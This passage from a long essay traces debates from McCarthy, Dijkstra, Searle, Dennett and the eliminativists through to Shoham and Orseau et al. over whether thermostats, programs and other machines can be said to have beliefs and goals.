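McCarthy's criteria could also lead him to ascribe fewer mental qualities to machines than other people did. He found it hard to credit a car with beliefs or goals, although a car is far more complicated than a thermostat. He also thought that Dennett had credited chess programs with too much. The programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, and McCarthy thought this explained many of their weaknesses. None of the programs could represent the thought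 that White might exploit Black's backward pawn by putting pressure on it.

### A thermostat set to 20 degrees

McCarthy's thermostat shows how the criteria apply to a machine whose workings are fully visible. It turns the heat on when the temperature is a degree below the setting, turns it off when it is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. For a setting of 20 degrees, his simplest *B* is as follows.

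| The thermostat's reading | The belief ascribed to it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 19 degrees or below | "The room is too cold" | Turns the heat on |
| Between 19 and 21 degrees | "The room is OK" | Leaves the heat as it is |
| 21 degrees or above | "The room is too hot" | Turns the heat off |

In all three states it also has the goal "The room should be OK". The belief depends on the thermostat's own reading, so it can be false. If someone puts the thermostat above a radiator, it may read 26 degrees in a 15-degree room. It then believes that the room is too hot and turns the heat off, which is rational given that belief.

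McCarthy checked this account against his criteria. The beliefs come from observation, they never contradict one another, and the thermostat acts on them as its goal requires. It does no reasoning, so it has no consequences to draw. McCarthy saw no reason to ascribe further beliefs to it. As he put it, the thermostat has no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on.

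That last omission limits what we can predict. When the reading is exactly 20 degrees, the heat is on if the room has been warming up from 18 and off if it has been cooling down from 22. The thermostat believes that the room is OK in both cases. We can use its beliefs and goal to predict when it will next switch the heat on or off, but not to work out whether the heat is on now.

The cipher comparison also causes trouble here, because a thermostat's behaviour, like a very short cipher, can be read in more than one way. We could predict the same switching by saying that the thermostat believes its own sensor is too cold, too hot or OK. Above the radiator, its beliefs about the room would be false but its beliefs about the sensor would be true. Stich raised the same problem about what the frog believes about the insect. If both accounts are reasonably good, then by McCarthy's own rule the thermostat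 has neither set of beliefs. He could reply that people install thermostats to control rooms, so the beliefs about the room are the useful ones to ascribe. But then what the thermostat believes depends partly on our purposes.

McCarthy considered it legitimate to ascribe a mental state to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. His thermostat meets this definition only in part. If Anna believes that the room is too cold, she may put on a jumper, complain, or close a window. None of this follows when the thermostat believes it, and McCarthy agreed that we need not say it understands the concept of "too cold". But both are in a state that cold rooms normally produce and that leads to turning up the heat. His critics went on to dispute whether that is enough for belief, and one of them, John Searle, soon used the same example against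 him.

McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. Doing so is a little more useful when we consider all possible thermostats, because the same three beliefs fit one with a bending metal strip and one with an electronic sensor. In an early draft of his 1983 article, he compared the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero. We would not bother with numbers if we never had to count more than one thing, but once we have them, it is simplest to include zero and one.

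### The stuck valve

McCarthy found more use for mental words when his own heating system developed a fault. Each floor had a thermostat that signaled a central unit to start or stop the flow of hot water to that floor. Another thermostat turned the furnace on and off to keep the central water supply at the right temperature. When the upstairs grew too hot, McCarthy wondered whether the upstairs thermostat or the furnace's thermostat had a false belief, but the cause was a stuck valve.

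The guesses were still useful, because a householder could check each one. If the upstairs thermostat had the false belief, it would be calling for heat in a hot room. If the furnace thermostat had it, the water would be hotter than its setting. If neither was true, the fault had to lie between the order to stop the water and the water itself. McCarthy described this in mental terms too, saying that the controller had "tried" to turn off the flow but "couldn't". From that description, a householder would know not to waste money on a new thermostat. But the controller's beliefs and goals would be the same if a wire had broken or a motor had burnt out, so someone had to look at the pipes to tell these faults from a stuck valve.

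Dennett thought malfunctions could be predicted only from the physical stance. He was right about the valve, which has no goal that would explain why it stuck. But the rest of the system was working normally, and one can find a broken part by asking what the working parts believe and are trying to do.

McCarthy also considered a thermostat whose wires to the furnace had been cut. It no longer does anything towards its goal, so it does badly on the criterion of rational action. He still wanted to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because this would help someone repair it. His excuse was that we may regard it as a broken temperature control system rather than a collection of parts. He ascribed knowledge to it because doing so was useful, though he might not have done so if he had applied his criteria strictly.

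The stuck valve also suggested to McCarthy what a better system would need. As he saw it, his own system did not know that it could not turn off the water, so it could not report the failure or adapt to it. The household adapted by shutting everything down until the whole house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. The system was physically able to do the same, and lacked only what McCarthy called the knowledge or the will. A designer could take this to mean that the system needs a way to detect whether each order has worked, a way to report when one has not, and a rule for what to do next.

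In 1983 McCarthy imagined a thermostat that knows each family member's preferred temperature and works out a compromise. Someone in a room that was too hot might suspect that a valve is stuck, that the thermostat is keeping the room warm for Grandpa, that it has mistaken her for Grandpa, or that it has forgotten what she likes. Each of these problems would need a different remedy. McCarthy pointed out that a child who could not read the technical appendix could still say "Tell it Grandpa's not here now", though the child would struggle to say the same thing in terms of circuits.

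### Dijkstra: words bring other words with them

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, wanted programmers to stop talking this way altogether. In *The fruits of misunderstanding* (1983), he complained of hearing about programs that try, want, believe and know things, and warned readers that it was naive to think the habit harmless. He explained why in *On anthropomorphism in science* (1985), a talk to philosophers at the University of Texas.

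Dijkstra's first example was a film of living amoebae that he had seen at the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. For some time the audience watched grey blots drift about. Then one began to divide, and when the last thin thread between the two halves broke, a hundred scientists sighed with relief. None of them had decided to credit the amoebae with a wish to be free. Any likeness between a person and a thing, he argued, is negligible compared with the differences. He thought that once we describe the thing in human terms, we can't control which human connotations come with them, and since most don't fit, the description misleads more than it helps.

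Dijkstra (1988), in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, thought one connotation of mental words was especially dangerous for programmers, the expectation that a small change will have a small effect. People are used to devices that work this way, such as a pencil that draws a slightly thicker line when pressed harder, and they think of themselves in much the same way. But changing a single bit in a program can alter its behaviour drastically. So someone who hears that a program "knows" how to work out a bill may wrongly expect it to cope with a slightly unusual one, as a clerk would.

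McCarthy's criteria restore some of the control that Dijkstra thought we lose when we use mental words. The *B* for the thermostat includes only three beliefs and none of the others a person might have. If a program handles ordinary bills but fails on slightly unusual ones, then under the criterion of obvious consequences we should ascribe to it something narrower than knowledge of billing. McCarthy also insisted on ascribing mental qualities one at a time. He wrote that saying a dog wants to go out doesn't commit us to saying that it can think "I want to go out" or that it knows it is a dog.

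McCarthy's requirements also address Dijkstra's joke about the history of physics. Dijkstra said that in antiquity stones fell because they wanted to reach the centre of the earth, and heavier stones wanted it more. When Galileo found that heavier stones fall no faster, he said, people had to add that they were also lazier. McCarthy required that ascribing a mental state to a thing distinguish its present state from other states it might be in, or from the states of other things. The desire to reach the centre of the earth is the same in every stone at every moment, so ascribing it to a stone gives us no information.

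But a list of beliefs restrains only people who consult it, and the scientists watching the amoebae did not consult one. Dijkstra was describing what people add without noticing. McCarthy partly agreed with him on this, warning in his 1983 article that we "can easily fool ourselves when there is something we want to believe".

Hullman takes up that warning. She now reads McCarthy's article mostly as a defence of the "debugging value" of imagining a program's state of mind when nobody is likely to mistake the program for something human in other ways. This fits the thermostats and the cash machine, but McCarthy had other uses in mind too. For example, he expected that a program for planning trips would itself have to ascribe knowledge to travel agents and airline computers. Hullman's own example is a suicidal person talking to a language model that writes as though it fully understands his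 situation and knows what is best for him. Taking that understanding for granted may be convenient for predicting what the model will write next, but it may not be in his interest. She thinks people are bad at recognising when they have slipped from reasoning "as if" a machine had a belief to projecting one onto it.

She does not conclude that only humans have beliefs. She thinks any line between systems that really warrant the word and systems for which it is merely convenient would be arbitrary. Researchers never observe a person's "real" beliefs either, and rely on the probabilities the person gives when asked. Her account of what belief is resembles McCarthy's, although she is closer to Dijkstra on the risks of talking about it.

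The case of the suicidal user also shows a gap in McCarthy's criterion for machines that make assertions. The criterion did not apply to thermostats, which send only commands, but a chatbot's user must judge it mostly by its assertions. If the chatbot writes "I understand how you feel", the criterion counts this as one of its beliefs unless we ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. But a model trained on human writing can produce the sentence without believing it or trying to deceive anyone. McCarthy's preference for fewer beliefs would favour this explanation if it accounts for the model's behaviour equally well.

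### Dijkstra: imagining the program run

Dijkstra's other argument was about how programmers think. He once heard a conference speaker begin a sentence with "When this guy wants to talk to that guy", meaning two components of a computer network, and quickly left the room. In 1988 he proposed that university departments fine undergraduates a quarter, graduate students two quarters and professors five dollars for such language. He expected the fines to pay for two scholarships after one semester.

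Dijkstra argued that mental words invite the programmer to identify with a component. People exist and act in time, so she imagines what the component will do first, what it will do next, and what might happen if a message arrives late. He called this operational reasoning. In his view, the number of cases grows far too quickly for anyone to consider them all, so she overlooks some and her design is full of errors.

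If two components each carry out ten steps in a fixed order, and either may run ahead of the other, their steps can interleave in 184,756 ways.

Dijkstra's alternative was to reason about the program's text, without considering what happens when a computer runs it. He illustrated the advantage with the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover an 8 by 8 board with two opposite corners removed. We can prove that they can't, without examining any arrangement, by colouring the board like a chessboard. Each domino covers one white and one black square, but the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The same argument applies to any rectangle with sides of even length. McCarthy had used this puzzle in 1979 as an example of a proof that we would want to call creative if a machine found it.

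Similar arguments work for programs. Suppose the two components exchange messages, and a component can receive only a message that is still on its way. The numbers of messages sent and received both start at zero. Sending a message adds one to the number sent, and a message can be on its way only if more have been sent than received. So the number received can never exceed the number sent, whatever order the steps happen in.

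Dijkstra's argument also conflicts most directly with McCarthy's here. McCarthy ascribed beliefs to machines partly because doing so lets us make general statements that no number of simulations could establish. Suppose we say that a component believes it has been sent a request whenever it has received one. The same proof then shows that it never believes this falsely. That statement uses a mental word but doesn't require us to imagine the program running. *B*(*s*, *p*) itself concerns a machine's state, whatever sequence of events led to it. So mental words do not force anyone to reason operationally, though Dijkstra said they did.

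Mental words might still mislead programmers. Dijkstra supported this claim about programmers' habits mostly with his own experience. In his 1985 talk, he described a group of computing scientists who spent several years trying to separate the "obligations" of a component's environment from the "responsibilities" of the component, before learning that the distinction made no sense. This may show that a human word can send researchers in the wrong direction, but he did not compare programmers who use such words with programmers who avoid them.

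Dijkstra's remedy resembled McDermott's, though McDermott gave a routine a meaningless name to find out whether it did anything impressive, and Dijkstra wanted to stop names from influencing a proof at all. In the introductory course he proposed, students would manipulate logical formulas with "true" and "false" renamed "black" and "white", so that they would not rely on intuition. They would prove their programs correct in a programming language that no computer on campus could run, so that nobody would be tempted to test them. In a note on a mathematical proof, Dijkstra (1989) regretted introducing the term "disposable" on the assumption that readers would know what he meant, and added "To hell with the 'meaningful identifiers!'" His course provoked enough discussion that the editors of *Communications of the ACM* printed the talk with critiques from colleagues, under the heading *Teaching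 Computing Science*.

Dijkstra was advising people who write programs and have the text in front of them. The users and repairers McCarthy had in mind often do not have the text, or have it but cannot tell what state the program is in. A proof that the controller's instructions were correct would not have helped with McCarthy's heating either. The upstairs would have stayed just as hot, because the fault was in the valve. The householder needs to know that the controller is trying to stop the water and that the water is still flowing.

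## Searle, Dennett and the eliminativists, 1980 to 1992

McCarthy was willing to say, literally, that a thermostat believes the room is too cold. Searle thought that a theory with this consequence must be false. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) wrote that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats do not. Real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and he did not think a thermostat could have beliefs like these. Searle admitted that he was asserting this without argument. His assertion gave McCarthy little reason to change his mind, since none of McCarthy's criteria required a belief to be anxious or superstitious.

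Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands things. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, it could answer that he had not eaten the hamburger. Searle imagined himself locked in a room, following English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese, and the symbols he passes back are answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it understands nothing either.

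Some critics replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, apply them in his head and still not understand a word. He added that if suitable inputs and outputs with a program between them were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, because we can describe digestion as information processing. His critics could say that the man now contains two systems, and that the one handling Chinese understands it even though the English speaker does not. Searle thought this absurd, arguing that the second system knows only which squiggle follows which. But that describes how the symbols look to the English speaker, and his critics had denied that the English speaker's understanding settles the question.

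### Thirsty people, thirsty lawns and French sentences

Searle did not object to everyday talk about machines, only to drawing conclusions about minds from it. People say that an automatic door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell, or that an adding machine knows how to add but not how to divide. He thought such remarks come naturally because tools serve our purposes and we extend our own intentionality to them. But he wrote that an adding machine understands nothing at all, whereas he at least understood some German.

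In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle explained the difference by comparing three sentences:

- "I am now thirsty." If this is true, the speaker has a conscious feeling that involves a desire to drink. Searle called this intrinsic intentionality, by which he meant simply the real thing.
- "My lawn is thirsty." The lawn is short of water, a situation in which the speaker would be thirsty, so he describes it as if it were. This is as-if intentionality. Searle stressed that it is not a kind of intentionality at all, since the lawn has none.
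- "In French, 'j'ai grand soif' means 'I am very thirsty.'" This is literally true, but the French words have their meaning only because people use them to express their thoughts. Searle called this derived intentionality. Maps and pictures have it too.

The booking example involves all three. The traveller really wants a seat to Boston. The stored request is really about Boston, but its meaning derives from the people who wrote and use the program. The remark that the program "knows" what he wants is an as-if description. Searle could therefore accept that the program contains information about Boston while denying that it knows anything.

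Searle called as-if descriptions "perfectly harmless". He himself said that his carburettor knows when to enrich the mixture and that his computer has a bigger memory than last year's. He expected such phrases to acquire new literal meanings as the metaphors died. But he thought it was a mistake to take them literally as claims about minds. His example was an article in a pharmacology journal that called the gut "a highly intelligent organ" and said the "gut brain" had a highly developed ability to make decisions. Searle asked whether anyone could seriously suppose that these decisions are no different from those of the brain in one's head.

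He also argued that anyone who denies the distinction will end up finding minds everywhere. Everything follows laws of nature, so everything behaves with some regularity, as if it were following a rule or pursuing an aim. If behaving as if one had an aim were the same as having one, everything would have a mind. A dropped stone would want to reach the centre of the earth, and would follow the rule *s* = ½*gt*² to get there. Dijkstra had told a joke about the same stone to mock careless language, but Searle used it to argue that a theory of mind on which stones and livers have beliefs cannot explain what distinguishes minds from other things.

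### The lectern and the thermostat

Dennett had raised a version of this objection to his own view in *True Believers* (1981). He claimed there that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He then considered the lectern in the lecture room. Suppose it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would stay put, and it does. If one correct prediction were enough, the lectern would be a believer, and so would anything else.

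Dennett excluded the lectern because the intentional stance does not help us predict anything about it that we could not predict already. We knew that it would stand still, and we chose the belief and the desire to fit. The same answer works for Searle's stone. We can calculate from the formula that it will fall about 4.9 metres in the first second, and we learn nothing more by adding that it wants to reach the centre of the earth. Adding this can even mislead us, because a person who wanted to get down and landed on a ledge would look for a way off it, and a stone would not.

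Dennett's answer still admits many things. He used the intentional stance to describe clams as keeping their shells shut until they are convinced that danger has passed, and some varieties of apple tree as more cautious than others about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second best, and used this idea to protect Dennett's water pump. Dennett conceded that these examples mixed serious attributions with metaphors and perhaps outright frauds. But he thought it hopeless to separate the systems that really have beliefs from those we merely treat as if they had them, as Searle insisted on doing.

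Dennett regarded the thermostat as a limiting case, about as poor an example of an intentional system as is worth discussing. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to different equipment. He therefore suggested crediting it only with a belief that some A is too F, and a disposition to do K when that is so.

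Dennett then imagined improving the device. He gave it an eye that can recognise shivering people and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. He also gave it enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and let it buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device becomes harder to move to another job without rebuilding it, and its internal states could be about fewer things. Eventually we can say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. Dennett saw "no magic moment" in this transition when the device starts to represent the world.

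One question is whether a thermostat has beliefs about the room or only about its own sensor. If an improved thermostat hears people complain of the cold and stops relying on the sensor above the radiator, it makes more sense to say that its beliefs are about the room.

Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern raises a further problem, because what we gain from the intentional stance depends on what we already know. An engineer who understands a thermostat gains nothing by mentioning its beliefs. The philosopher Robert Nozick had asked about Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. They would have no more need to ascribe beliefs to us than the engineer has to ascribe them to a thermostat. If that meant we had no beliefs from their point of view, whether something has beliefs would depend on the observer's ignorance.

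Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict the exact finger movements a stockbroker would make to phone in an order for 500 shares, but they would miss a pattern if they didn't see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett also imagined someone overhearing Mrs Gardner on the telephone as she asks a man whether he is bringing the boss home within the hour and tells him to pick up some wine. The listener can predict that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian could predict this only by calculating what happens at every junction on the way. Dennett said that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

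This means Dennett can no longer deny that the lectern has beliefs just because we already knew what it would do, since the Martians already know what we will do. He has to say that its behaviour contains no pattern that attributing a belief would pick out. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, called the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many stimuli, and its desire for food connects these cases when no single chemical explanation covers just them. We do not need a desire to connect the occasions on which a simple thermostat closes its switch, because one mechanism explains them all.

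### How much error a real pattern can contain

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tried to say when a pattern exists, whether or not anyone notices it. He used the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which a series is random if no description of it is shorter than a complete listing. So data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the listing.

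Dennett illustrated this with six pictures, labelled A to F, each made of 900 dots. The same program printed them all in ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to form five black bars, a pattern Dennett called "bar code". The program also added random errors, at different rates for different pictures. Bedau and Humphreys (2008) give the rates as 25, 10, 25, 1, 33 and 50 per cent in *Emergence*, a collection that reprints the paper.

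Listing every dot in a 900-dot picture takes 900 bits. Alternatively, one can describe the bar code pattern once and then specify which dots depart from it. If each dot has the same probability *p* of being wrong, even the best method needs on average about 900 × [*p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*))] bits to specify those dots.

| Picture | Share of dots that are wrong | Expected number of wrong dots | Bits needed to identify them |
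|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 |

Describing the bar code pattern itself takes a few more bits. The saving is large for D and small for E, but on this test both contain the pattern. There is no saving for F, so Dennett concluded that it does not contain the pattern, even though the same program printed it. The result also depends on finding a good way to list the exceptions. If we identify each wrong dot by its number, at about ten bits a number, the ninety exceptions in B already take 900 bits.

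We often do not need to know which dots are exceptions. Someone who cares only about how noisy a picture is can describe both A and C as bar code with 25 per cent noise, although different dots are wrong in each. Someone else may care only about the bars.

Dennett used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off, to extend his argument from patterns of dots to beliefs. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and any other cell turns off or stays off. The moving shapes that this rule produces could in principle be used to build a computer that plays chess against itself. Dennett cites an estimate that one such construction would fill about ten trillion cells. An observer who knew only the rule could predict the grid perfectly, but would have to update trillions of cells through many thousands of steps.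 An observer who realised that the computer was playing chess could predict White's move by working out the best one in her head, though she would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray debris might break the computer.

This argument has a gap. "White will take the rook" is short mainly because it leaves out almost everything about the cells, whereas Chaitin's definition concerns descriptions that leave out nothing. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) criticises Dennett on this point, arguing that data scientists' practice does not fit his picture of high-level models as compressed records of detailed behaviour. It concludes that the traditional justification for real patterns is in doubt.

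Dennett's other test, which needs no complete listing, was whether someone could get rich by betting on the pattern. Suppose that Jones bets on the next dot in a series as noisy as picture E, and expects to be wrong about a third of the time. Brown has found a complicated pattern in what Jones treats as noise, and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown says that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance, but Jones can point to his winnings, which he would not have if he were betting on an illusion. If they win or lose a pound on each bet, Jones gains an average of 34 pence a bet and Brown gains 90. But if Brown's calculations take so long that Jones can make three bets for every one of Brown's, Jones earns slightly more.

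Brown and Jones can also disagree about a person, whom Dennett calls Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires mostly agree, but each simplifies in his own way, so their predictions sometimes differ. Brown may be wrong about whether she will order steak or lobster, and Jones about whether she will kill herself. Each expected some errors and treats these as noise. Dennett held that if both accounts keep predicting well, and neither man can find anything in his errors that would help him improve, no deeper fact makes one account the true description of what Ella believes. An interpretation can still be simply wrong, for instance if its defender has to claim that she mistook bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates.

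The philosopher Donald Davidson, who also tied belief to interpretation, had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett thought this made the differences sound too trivial, because switching temperature scales doesn't change anyone's bets. McCarthy's more cautious rule would credit Ella only with the beliefs on which both accounts agree. None of these views settles whom to trust when the predictions differ. Two technicians might each have an account of a program's goals that has worked for years, and still disagree about what it will do in an emergency.

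Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the noisy pattern in behaviour corresponds to a pattern of structures in the brain, like sentences in an inner language. The six pictures did come about in a similar way, since the program printed exact bars and errors then obscured them. Dennett made further pictures to show that patterns can also arise in other ways. He scattered black dots more densely around five positions, then repeatedly chose a small window at random and gave every dot inside it the majority colour. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although no step specified a bar. He suggested that words may similarly make people's beliefs look more definite than the brain states that produce their behaviour.

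### If nobody has beliefs

Searle and Dennett agreed that people have beliefs, but eliminativists doubted even that. The philosopher Lycan remarks that nobody quite accepts this startling doctrine without qualification, but he counts Paul and Patricia Churchland, and Stich "in some moods", among those who have thought it a good bet.

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that folk psychology is a theory and so could turn out to be false. Its rough laws relate mental states such as fear and desire in much the same way that laws of physics relate quantities such as mass and force. For example, people who fear something want it not to happen, and people who want something and believe they can get it by a certain action will take that action unless they have conflicting desires or prefer another way.

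Churchland thought that folk psychology, our everyday way of explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires, was probably false. He argued that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how someone catches a ball on the run. Because it treats learning as storing and handling beliefs, it cannot explain how infants learn to do that in the first place. He also complained that we explain people's behaviour hardly any better than Sophocles did. Meanwhile, physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience were growing into a single account of human beings, and beliefs and desires had no place in it. He compared folk psychology's position to that of alchemy when modern chemistry was taking shape. He thought we should take seriously the possibility that folk psychology would be abandoned too, but he did not claim to have proved that it would be.

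Stich's 1983 argument, as Horgan and Woodward summarise it, was different. He argued that a mature psychology will probably contain nothing we can identify with beliefs, and that if so, people have no beliefs. He wanted psychologists to describe inner states by their form alone, without mentioning what they are about. Searle had argued that computers understand nothing, because they only handle symbols by their form. If Stich was right, psychologists would describe people much as Searle described computers.

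So eliminativism does not help someone who thinks that people really believe things while machines only seem to. An eliminativist rejects the traveller's wants along with the booking program's knowledge. This would undermine Searle's distinction, because he explained both as-if and derived intentionality by contrast with the real intentionality of people. Nor would a machine fall short of us by having no beliefs, since we would have none either. Churchland expected "artificial (but real) intelligence" to arrive eventually, but he doubted that researchers would produce it by imitating the outward signs of intelligence, the way alchemists had tried to make gold.

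Churchland's history of folk psychology also counts against talk of machine beliefs, for a different reason from Searle's. People once meant it literally when they said that the wind was angry, the moon jealous and the river generous. Over the last two or three thousand years, they have stopped explaining anything except the higher animals in this way. To an eliminativist, explaining a thermostat by its beliefs extends a failing theory to yet another thing it does not fit.

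Some critics thought eliminativism refuted itself, since anyone who asserts it must presumably believe it. Paul Churchland answered with an analogy borrowed from Patricia Churchland, in which someone in the seventeenth century denies that living things contain a vital spirit and is told that without one he would be dead and unable to deny anything. Both that reply and the objection to eliminativism assume the theory being questioned.

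The more serious objection is that folk psychology works. Churchland granted that ordinary people predict one another with remarkable success. Dennett pointed out that we can easily predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at him, but that it would be hopeless to try to predict this by tracing the light into his eye and the signals through his nerves. He compared folk psychology with astrology, whose followers also see patterns everywhere, and noted that people have got rich by selling astrology's patterns but never by betting on them.

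Churchland suspected that folk psychology owes its success partly to selective use and forced interpretation. Dennett's reply to Skinner applies here, because forced interpretation cannot explain correct predictions made in advance. Churchland's comparison with alchemy is harder to dismiss, because alchemists could produce some of the effects they wanted even though their theory was false. Success shows that folk psychology tracks some pattern in what people do, but not that the pattern comes from inner states of the kind Fodor described.

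Dennett added that a more accurate theory need not replace a convenient one. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics for most purposes, although Einstein's is more accurate. Neuroscientists may one day predict much of what we now treat as noise in human behaviour, but if their calculations are slow and difficult enough, people will have good reason to keep talking about beliefs. This defence depends on folk psychology's long record with people and animals. A new kind of machine has no such record, so we have to find out whether talking about its beliefs helps us predict what it does.

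### Which disagreements are about the word

Evidence could settle some of these disputes. Fodor expected scientists to find sentence-like structures in the brain that correspond to beliefs, and Churchland expected them to find something quite different. At least one of them must be wrong about the brain. Evidence could also settle whether there is a better practical way to predict people, and Dennett offered to discuss odds with anyone who wanted to bet on whether one would be found.

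McCarthy, Dennett and Searle could agree that the thermostat feels nothing, and agree on all its wiring and on when it will turn on the heat. They could still disagree about whether it believes the room is too cold, because they require different things of a belief. More facts would therefore not settle the argument. In a footnote to *True Believers*, Dennett suggested that people who argue over whether most of anyone's beliefs are true are probably "calling a different phenomenon belief", and the same could be true of people who argue about thermostats.

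Stich (1986), in *Leaving belief behind*, thought that theorists were not free to choose what "belief" means. The word gets its ordinary meaning from folk psychology, so theorists who give it a quite different meaning are not talking about beliefs at all. By this standard, McCarthy might have described the thermostat correctly and used the wrong word. But ordinary meanings change. If the meaning of "perceive" changes as the meaning of "memory" did for computers, which Searle expected, it could become literally true that thermostats perceive changes in temperature, even if thermostats stay the same.

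The dispute over eliminativism could also become partly a dispute about words. Chemists went on talking about gold after they rejected the alchemists' theory of it, but they stopped believing in phlogiston, a substance supposed to escape from burning things, when they rejected the theory of phlogiston. If neuroscientists found states that do only some of what we expect of beliefs, they could agree about all the findings and still argue over whether they had discovered what beliefs really are or that there are none.

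Searle and Dennett disagreed about what it would take for a robot that behaves exactly like a person to have beliefs. Searle accepted that we would find it irresistible to credit such a robot with mental states, as long as we knew nothing more about it. If we then learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did, he thought, we would regard it as an ingenious dummy. For Dennett, believing something is just being a system whose best predictive interpretation includes that belief, so a robot that we could predict in this way as well as we predict a person would be a believer. Searle held that it also matters whether the robot's physical processes have the brain's power to produce mental states. On this view, two robots could differ in this respect and still behave identically, so we could not find out by watching them or by agreeing on how to use the word "belief".

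## Tests of when an intentional description adds anything, 1993 to 2026

Dennett denied that a lectern is a believer because ascribing beliefs to it does not help anyone predict anything new. He mostly left observers to judge when such ascriptions do help. Computer scientists have since tried to replace this judgement with conditions a programmer can check or scores a computer can calculate.

In *Agent-oriented programming* (1993), the computer scientist Yoav Shoham wanted people to write programs in mental terms from the start. His programs would consist of agents that inform one another, make requests and promises, and sometimes refuse. In one scenario, a welding robot at a car factory turns down a request from Brenda because it has already promised to weld cars for Alfred. Shoham called something an agent if people view its state as made up of beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments,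 and he accepted that people can view anything this way.

Shoham's example was a light switch, which he had first used in 1989. We can coherently treat the switch as a very cooperative agent that can transmit current at will and does so exactly when it believes we want it to. We tell it what we want by flicking it. A working switch will never contradict this account, but the account "does not buy us anything", because we already have a simpler mechanical one.

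Shoham therefore asked programmers who use a mental word to give a precise theory of the mental state, close to the word's ordinary meaning, and to show that the machine fits the theory. He also asked them to show that the theory helps in analysing or designing the machine, which a theory of the light switch's beliefs would not do.

Computer networks were a better case. Engineers already said things like "processor A does not yet know that the network is back up, and B knows this, so B will wait." To make this exact, researchers defined a processor as knowing a fact if the fact holds in every state of the whole network that is compatible with the processor's own current state. They used the definition to prove that networks would behave correctly. In principle they could have replaced every "knows" with a statement about the states of the processors, but the result would have been hard to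 follow. Oddly, the definition implies that a processor knows everything that follows from what it knows. Shoham thought this was harmless for simple messages but made the definition unusable for reasoning about some kinds of cryptography, which are secure only because nobody can work out certain consequences in a reasonable time.

### Agents against devices

Programmers can still disagree about whether a theory adds anything. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg turned the question into a calculation. They compared two kinds of hypothesis about a system whose moves they could observe. A device hypothesis is a fixed rule that gives the system's next move for each input. An agent hypothesis is that the system has a goal and usually makes the best move towards it. Both allow for some errors. Each assigns a probability to every move, and multiplying these gives the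 probability of the whole sequence. By Bayes' rule, if we begin with even odds, the odds that the system is an agent are the sequence's probability under the agent hypothesis divided by its probability under the device hypothesis.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses were that the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons. Under the device hypotheses, its next move depended on its last move and what was in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion different rules.

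There are so many rules that one will often fit the triangle's behavior, but nobody knows in advance which one. The first time the triangle faces a given situation, the rules taken together give each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. If it turns left, the probability of left rises to 2/5 the next time it faces that situation, and to 1/2 the time after that if it turns left again. The device model therefore predicts badly while it learns the triangle's habits. The agent model needs to infer only which balloon the triangle is after and how often it errs.

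The table gives the total surprise, in bits, of the triangle's moves under each kind of hypothesis, converted from the figures Orseau and colleagues report. Each bit of difference doubles the odds in favour of the hypothesis with the lower total.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 26 | 54 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
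| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Headed for the magenta balloon, then for the green one | 93 | 44 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The odds were more than 900 to 1 that the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon was an agent. The triangle that wandered on its way to the blue balloon also counted as an agent, because it would have been very hard to reach the balloon by following a reactive rule.

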